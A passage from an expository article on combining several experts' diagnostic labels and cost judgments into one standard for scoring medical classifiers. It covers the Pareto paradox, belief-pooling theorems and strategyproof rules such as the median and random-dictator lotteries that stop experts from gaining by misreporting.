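| Patient does not | 0.1 × 4 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.25 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.85 × 4 = 3.5 | 0.36 |

The group would have to consider a complication two and a half times as bad as isolation if the patient has tuberculosis, and about a third as bad if not. No single set of values fits both cases. The conflict disappears only if the experts share their probabilities or their values, or if one of them gets no weight.

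The paradox also disappears if the group's values may vary freely from state to state, since any weighted sum is then acceptable. Mongin doesn't regard this as a solution. Doubling the probability of a state has the same effect on decisions as doubling the importance of everything that happens in it, so we can no longer infer the group's beliefs from its choices. Bayesianism, he writes, "vanishes at the same time as the paradox". He also tried an intermediate theory, which recovers probabilities by asking what people would prefer if they held a specified different belief. Dictatorship returned under that theory, though possibly only for some of the states.

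Two-class labels put an analyst in this position because a miss can happen only to a sick patient and a false alarm only to a healthy one. Each cost therefore applies in only one state, and only the products of probabilities and costs affect the label. As a result, the analyst can't separate b from c using the labels. For the same reason, a hospital that only wants to label a film can add up its experts' expected losses without settling on a group probability.

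### Is that kind of agreement worth respecting?

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that if the premises can't all hold, the Pareto condition should be dropped. (He wrote the paper in 1997, and it influenced the field long before a journal published it.) The surgeon and the specialist agree on the label only because their disagreements about the probability and about c cancel out, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity. The surgeon would choose a negative label if both put the probability at 0.525, and the specialist would if both had a c of 0.45.

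He argues that a group needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and that a preference isn't itself a reason. The reasons have to come from the probabilities and values behind the members' preferences. Agreement on a preference therefore gives the group a good reason only when members also share those probabilities and values. Otherwise the agreement is a coincidence. The argument doesn't require anyone to be irrational, and the surgeon and the specialist can each defend their label.

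Mongin distinguishes the Pareto condition from the democratic principle that whatever people unanimously decide should be done. A decision can bind a group regardless of why its members voted for it. For example, if a surgeon and a specialist are jointly in charge of a patient and agree to treat, their authority may be enough to justify treatment. But their authority is irrelevant if the hospital wants to use their label in an answer key for testing classifiers, and their agreement is weak evidence that the label is a good one.

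The hospital need not overrule the two experts whenever averages disagree with them. If the surgeon is right that the probability is 0.9, both experts will still want a positive label after sharing what they know, because 0.9 is above both thresholds. If the specialist is right that it is 0.15, the surgeon will switch to a negative label. A gap this wide suggests that one expert has seen something the other hasn't, and it seems wiser to find out what before averaging.

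### Respecting only agreement that rests on shared beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, turned Mongin's objection into a theorem. They illustrate it with two gentlemen who are about to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Each man's expected value from fighting is therefore at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so both prefer to fight. But if they fight, one of them will die, and the average of their values will be −2 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the gentlemen's agreement is no argument for the duel, not that this settles whether it should take place.

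They therefore restrict the Pareto condition to options whose outcome probabilities all members agree on. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of the members' values. The weights for beliefs can differ from the weights for values.

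Surprisingly, a condition about shared beliefs also constrains how to combine different ones. The proof starts from an event to which every member gives a probability of one half. Every member is indifferent between a bet on the event and the same bet against it, so the group must be indifferent too, and must also give the event a probability of one half. Because the theorem assumes that events can be divided as finely as one likes, there are enough such events to determine the group's probability for every event, and only a weighted sum of the members' probabilities fits them all.

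The surgeon and the specialist fall outside the restricted condition because they disagree about how likely a positive label is to be a false alarm. The hospital may therefore use the averages of 0.525 and 0.67 and label the film negative. Gilboa and colleagues mention that Howard Raiffa described the same conflict in 1968. In his example, every expert on a panel prefers one option, but their average probabilities and values favour another. Raiffa thought the averages were right.

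The theorem allows dictators and even negative weights unless further conditions are added. It also doesn't determine how to put two experts' costs on a common scale, and here the choice of scale decides the label.

### Weaker conditions still

Recent work has found agreement that is spurious even by the standards of Gilboa and colleagues. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) considers people who can give only a range of probabilities and who withhold judgment when the range doesn't settle which option is better. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other these values are swapped. Both think the probability of the first state is between 0.2 and 0.8.

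At a probability of 0.8, the reform has an expected value of 10 for Ann, and at 0.2 it has the same value for Bob. So neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. If the group had to respect this shared reluctance, it couldn't say so either, even though the reform's average value to the two of them is −20 in both states. Ann and Bob have the same beliefs, but their reluctance comes from opposite ends of the range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group that always respects such reluctance must ignore some members' values, unless all members hold the same single probability. They propose respecting it only when the members have the same preferences over the outcomes at stake. An analyst runs a similar risk by counting two experts' refusals to label a film as agreement that it is borderline.

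Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects to averaging beliefs because the result depends on whether the group averages before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose the surgeon and the specialist receive a test result that both agree doubles the odds of tuberculosis. The surgeon's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and the specialist's from 0.15 to 0.26. Averaging their probabilities after the test gives 0.60, but averaging them before the test and then doubling the odds gives 0.69. A geometric average, which for two classes means averaging the log-odds, gives the same result either way.

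| | Before the test | Each expert updates, then the group averages | The group averages, then updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Geometric average | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With a threshold of 0.67, the ordinary average gives a negative label in one order and a positive label in the other. Dietrich weakens the Pareto condition so that it applies only when members agree on the probability of every event, and requires the group to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. He proves that, with three or more states and a continuity condition, the group must then combine values by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted geometric average.

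If any expert with positive weight considers something impossible, the geometric average gives it zero probability. This can help when experts have different evidence. Suppose a patient has tuberculosis, cancer or Valley Fever. The surgeon has a test result that rules out Valley Fever and considers the other two equally likely. The specialist has a result that rules out tuberculosis and considers cancer and Valley Fever equally likely. Together, the results show that the patient has cancer. An ordinary average leaves the probability of cancer at 50%, while the geometric average raises it to 100%. But if an expert rules out a disease by mistake, no later evidence can raise the group's probability of that disease above zero.

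Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, use "complementary ignorance" for this kind of agreement, where people give the same probability only because each lacks what the other knows. The restricted condition of Gilboa and colleagues requires the group to respect such agreement. Pivato and Tchouante's broader objection, which also applies to Dietrich, is that one theorem shouldn't settle both how to combine beliefs, which is a question about evidence, and how to combine values, which is a question of ethics.

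Two weaker Pareto conditions separate the group's values from its beliefs. The first covers only options that depend on events about which people with very different beliefs still nearly agree. Forecasters who disagree about tomorrow's temperature, for instance, will all give a probability of about one half that its tenth decimal digit is even. This condition makes the group's values a weighted sum of the members' values and leaves its beliefs unrestricted. The second covers only choices between options with two possible outcomes, where everyone ranks the outcomes in the same order. If each member has a single probability for every event, this condition makes the group's beliefs a weighted average of the members' beliefs and leaves its values unrestricted.

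A hospital can accept the condition on values and reject the one on beliefs. It would then combine its experts' costs in a weighted sum, whose weights it would still have to justify, and take its probabilities from a better source than the experts' average, such as a calibrated model or the pooled test results. To score classifiers on patients whose diagnoses it has since confirmed, it needs only a group c, not a group probability.

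## Can experts steer the result by misreporting their labels?

An expert who will have to work with the chosen classifier has a stake in how the hospital scores the candidates. If they also know how the hospital combines labels, they may get a result they prefer by exaggerating their labels rather than reporting them honestly.

### Exaggeration moves the mean but not the median

Suppose the hospital infers each clinician's cost parameter from their labels and averages the results, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, to get 0.30. The clinician whose parameter is 0.6 thinks this average is too low. If this clinician calls every film negative, their inferred parameter becomes 1.0 and the mean rises to 0.43. Their extra loss on the 1,000 films, compared with using their own threshold, then falls from 22.5 to about 7, while the combined extra loss of the other two clinicians rises from 20 to 49.

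The other two can retaliate by calling every film positive, which makes their cost parameters look like 0. The mean is then 0.33, and none of the three can get a result they prefer by changing their labels again. This mean happens to be close to the honest one, but the three sets of labels now contain no information about the films.

A much smaller shift can change which classifier the hospital buys. At c = 0.30, the classifier with 6 misses and 5 false alarms scores slightly better than the one with 4 misses and 10 false alarms. Below c = 2/7, or about 0.29, the second classifier scores better. If only the clinician at 0.1 exaggerates, the mean falls to 0.27, and the hospital buys the classifier with fewer misses, as this clinician wanted.

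None of this works against the median. The clinician at 0.6 can report any value above 0.2 without changing the median, and a report below 0.2 moves it further from 0.6. The clinician at 0.1 can only leave the median unchanged or raise it, and the clinician at 0.2 already has the result they want. The median is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, give the general argument that an expert on one side of the median can move it only further from their own value. The argument requires single-peaked preferences, which experts with linear measures have.

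Groups can't manipulate the median of an odd-sized panel either. To raise the median, at least one person at or below it would have to report a higher threshold, and the higher median would leave that person worse off.

Other rules besides the median have this property. Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024), in *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*, credit Moulin with characterising the strategyproof rules for such preferences in 1980. For example, the hospital could add two fixed votes for a guideline's threshold of 0.3 to the clinicians' votes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The median of all five is 0.3, and the clinicians still can't gain by lying, because they can't change the fixed votes.

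### Experts who want the classifier to copy them

*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) studies a setting without costs or probabilities. Several experts label the same cases, and each wants the classifier to agree with their own labels as often as possible. There is no true class, and the developer wants to minimise the total number of disagreements. The classifier has to come from a limited set, such as the rules a spam filter can express. Without that limit, the developer could let the majority decide each case separately, and nobody would gain by voting against their own opinion.

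Their example is a company that wants to filter messages sent to all employees. Managers label the last 1,000 messages as spam or work-related. The head of research and development thinks that about 90% of the messages from Sales are useless, and may mark all of them as spam to make sure the filter catches them. The head of Sales suspects this and may mark all of them as work-related.

Suppose the filter must either block every message from Sales or let them all through, and three managers label 20 of these messages.

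| Manager | Spam | Work-related |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 18 | 2 |
| Sales | 2 | 18 |
| Finance | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 29 | 31 |

Letting the messages through contradicts 29 labels and blocking them contradicts 31, so the company lets them through. The head of research disagrees with the filter on 18 messages. If they mark the other two as spam as well, the totals reverse and the filter blocks everything from Sales. The head of research then disagrees with it on only two messages. The head of Sales can undo this by marking all 20 messages as work-related. Meir and colleagues add that people who don't understand the algorithm may still try to influence it, and that even a clumsy attempt contaminates the data.

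### Choosing between two classifiers

When there are only two options, the company can stop this by counting managers instead of labels. All 20 of a manager's votes go to the option that manager prefers, so the messages get through by 40 votes to 20. A manager who lies can only move their votes to the option they don't want.

The drawback is that the rule doesn't account for how narrowly each manager prefers an option. Meir and colleagues prove that the rule never produces more than three times the minimum number of disagreements. The winning side has at least half the votes, and each manager on that side agrees with the choice on at least half the messages. At least a quarter of all labels therefore agree with the choice, and at most three-quarters disagree. The other option would disagree with at least that first quarter, so the ratio is at most 3.

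No strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio unless it makes random choices. The proof compares three situations, shown here for two experts and 21 cases.

| Situation | First expert | Second expert | Disagreements if all cases are positive | Disagreements if all are negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 positive | 10 positive, 11 negative | 11 | 31 |
| 2 | 21 positive | 21 negative | 21 | 21 |
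| 3 | 11 positive, 10 negative | 21 negative | 31 | 11 |

The second expert always prefers "negative", and can make situation 1 look like situation 2, or the reverse, by changing their labels. A strategyproof rule must therefore choose the same classifier in both. The first expert can do the same with situations 2 and 3, so the rule must choose the same classifier in all three. If it chooses "positive", it causes 31 disagreements in situation 3, where "negative" would cause only 11. If it chooses "negative", it causes 31 in situation 1, where "positive" would cause only 11. The ratio of 31 to 11 is about 2.8, and it approaches 3 as the number of cases grows.

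Chance reduces the guarantee to 2. Meir and colleagues choose each option with a probability proportional to the square of its votes, so the filter lets the messages through with a probability of 40²/(40² + 20²), or 80%. To see why this works, let w be the share of experts who prefer the better option. In the worst case, they agree with it completely and the rest barely prefer the other one. The worse option then causes (1 + w)/(1 − w) times as many disagreements as the better one. Weighting the two options by their probabilities gives an expected ratio of at most

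1 / (w² + (1 − w)²),

which peaks at 2 when the experts split evenly. Again, no strategyproof rule can do better. A rule that uses chance must use the same probabilities in all three situations above, so in situation 1 or 3 it expects at least 21 disagreements where 11 were possible.

### Three or more classifiers

With three or more options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting result from the 1970s, limits which rules can be strategyproof. It applies to rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If every option can win and voters may rank the options in any order, the only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships.

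Balkanski and Zhu show how this carries over to labels. For example, three classifiers might label nine films, which are ordered by their probability of disease. One calls every film positive, one calls only the last three positive, and one calls none positive. For each of the six possible rankings of these classifiers, there is a set of labels that leads an expert to rank them that way. A rule that picks a classifier from labels can therefore serve as a voting rule. The rule must also be able to pick each classifier. If it never picked one of them, its error ratio would be infinite when every expert's labels matched that classifier, because zero disagreements were possible. The theorem therefore applies, and one expert decides which classifier the rule picks.

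Following a dictator can contradict far more labels than necessary. Suppose the dictator calls no film positive and 100 other experts call exactly the last three positive. The rule follows the dictator and contradicts 300 labels, while the second classifier contradicts only three. This ratio grows in proportion to the number of experts.

The three classifiers in this proof could be one model at three thresholds, but choosing the median threshold doesn't always remove the incentive to lie. It does when experts agree on which films are more likely to show disease, because then no expert likes the middle threshold least. Suppose, however, that an expert calls the third to sixth films positive and the rest negative. This expert disagrees with "none positive" on four films, with "all positive" on five and with "last three positive" on seven. If two colleagues want "all positive" and "last three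 positive", honestly reporting a preference for "none positive" makes "last three positive" the median, which is the worst result for this expert. Pretending to want "all positive" makes that the median instead. Experts who differ in skill or beliefs, as real radiologists do, may thus have reasons to misreport even under a rule based on the median.

### Picking an expert at random

A lottery does much better than a fixed dictator. The developer draws one expert at random and uses the classifier that best matches that expert's labels. The chosen expert gets their favourite classifier and the others have no influence, so nobody has a reason to lie. Meir and colleagues prove that with n equally important experts, the expected number of disagreements is at most 3 − 2/n times the minimum, for any set of classifiers.

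The proof uses disagreement as a distance. Let r be the average share of cases on which the best overall classifier disagrees with an expert. Suppose the lottery picks expert j.

1. Where another expert disagrees with the chosen classifier, that expert disagrees with j, or j disagrees with the classifier. The first distance is therefore at most the sum of the other two.
2. The chosen classifier is at least as close to j as the best overall classifier is, so the distance from j to the classifier averages at most r.
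3. The distance between two experts is at most the sum of their distances to the best overall classifier, which averages 2r. But one time in n, the two experts are the same person and the distance is zero, so the average is at most (2 − 2/n)r.

Adding the last two results gives a bound of (3 − 2/n)r. If, for each expert, some available classifier matches that expert's labels perfectly, the distance in step 2 is zero and the bound falls to (2 − 2/n)r.

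Meir, Almagor and colleagues (2011) proved in *Tight Bounds for Strategyproof Classification* that, under mild technical conditions, no strategyproof rule has a better general guarantee. They used Gibbard's theorem about voting rules that involve chance, which leaves few strategyproof rules other than lotteries over dictators. The worst case occurs when one expert slightly prefers a classifier that everyone else finds terrible. A strategyproof rule can't take account of how slight that preference is, because the expert could exaggerate it.

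With ten experts, the lottery contradicts on average at most 2.8 times as many labels as the best classifier does. If the best classifier contradicts 2% of the labels, the limit is 5.6%, which may be acceptable in exchange for honest labels. If it contradicts 20%, the limit is 56%, which is worse than tossing a coin for each case. Meir and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees are not very useful when the best classifier contradicts more than 5% to 10% of the labels.

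The guarantee also weakens slightly when experts label only a sample of the cases they care about. A manager who considers most messages from Sales to be spam might by chance get a sample of useful ones and then gain by mislabelling them. Meir and colleagues show that the bound still nearly holds if the sample is large enough and experts don't lie for a tiny gain.

### Does it help to know the likely answer?

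A developer may have a good guess about the best classifier, perhaps from last year's labels. Balkanski and Zhu call this guess "advice" and ask whether a strategyproof rule can benefit from it without doing too badly when it is wrong. The table shows the number of disagreements divided by the minimum possible, for one setting of their rules.

| Classifiers to choose from | Uses chance? | If the advice is right | If the advice is wrong |
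|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No | At most 1.5 | At most 9 |
| Two | Yes | At most 1.5 | At most 3 |

A version of the rule that doesn't use chance gives the advice extra votes. At this setting they equal 60% of the experts' votes, or 36 in the spam filter example, so advice to block the messages would win by 56 votes to 40. A developer who trusts the advice less can give it fewer votes, which improves the guarantee when the advice is wrong but weakens it when the advice is right.

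With three or more classifiers, advice helps little. Once the advice is fixed, the rule is an ordinary strategyproof rule. To guarantee anything when the advice is wrong, it must be able to pick every classifier, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it is a dictatorship. It then follows the dictator's choice even when the advice is right. Randomized rules do only slightly better. If such a rule improves on a ratio of 3 − 2/n when the advice is right, its ratio when the advice is wrong can grow in proportion to the number of experts.

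Deals between experts are even harder to prevent. An expert who is indifferent between two classifiers can misreport to help a colleague. Caragiannis and colleagues consider classifiers that must label a fixed number of cases positive, as when a school has a fixed number of places. They prove that any rule that prevents such deals must sometimes reject a classifier that matches everyone's labels exactly, so its error ratio is infinite, even if the rule uses chance. Preventing deals is a very demanding standard, and most developers would probably settle for a rule that no individual can exploit.

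### When is this a realistic worry?

The best evidence of misreporting in this literature concerns sales forecasts, not classifier labels. Balkanski and Zhu cite research on the clothing chain Zara, whose store managers report how much of each item they expect to sell. Managers earn more when their own store sells more, and there is evidence that they misreported demand when a popular item was in short supply. This suggests that people with a stake in an algorithm's output sometimes give it false data.

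*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that labellers also have an incentive to misreport when developers train chatbots on people's preferences. Standard reward models rank options by their Borda count, which voters can manipulate. In the earlier example with five experts, classifier B had a Borda count of 0.7 and A had 0.6, although three experts preferred A. If two of those three pretend to prefer C, the inferior copy of B, to B, then B's count falls to 0.5 and A wins. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends the definition of strategyproofness to this kind of training and adds a weaker version that lets labellers gain a little by lying. These arguments describe what labellers could gain by misreporting and are not based on observations of their behaviour.

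The risk of misreporting is probably low when radiologists label old films for a research dataset, since they gain nothing from the result. It is higher when a few people label cases for a system that will govern their own work, such as clinicians choosing their department's software. Each expert also has less influence on a larger panel. Changing one report from 0.6 to 1.0 moves the mean by 0.13 on a panel of three, but by only 0.004 on a panel of 100.

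For a single threshold, using the median protects against misreporting with little drawback. A lottery over experts has much larger drawbacks, and a developer who has no reason to suspect lying will usually do better by minimising disagreements and checking the labels for signs of exaggeration. The clear-cut films used to detect overlooked disease would also expose a clinician who pretends to have a cost parameter of 1.0, but not one who reports 0.8 instead of 0.6, which would still raise the mean from 0.30 to 0.37.
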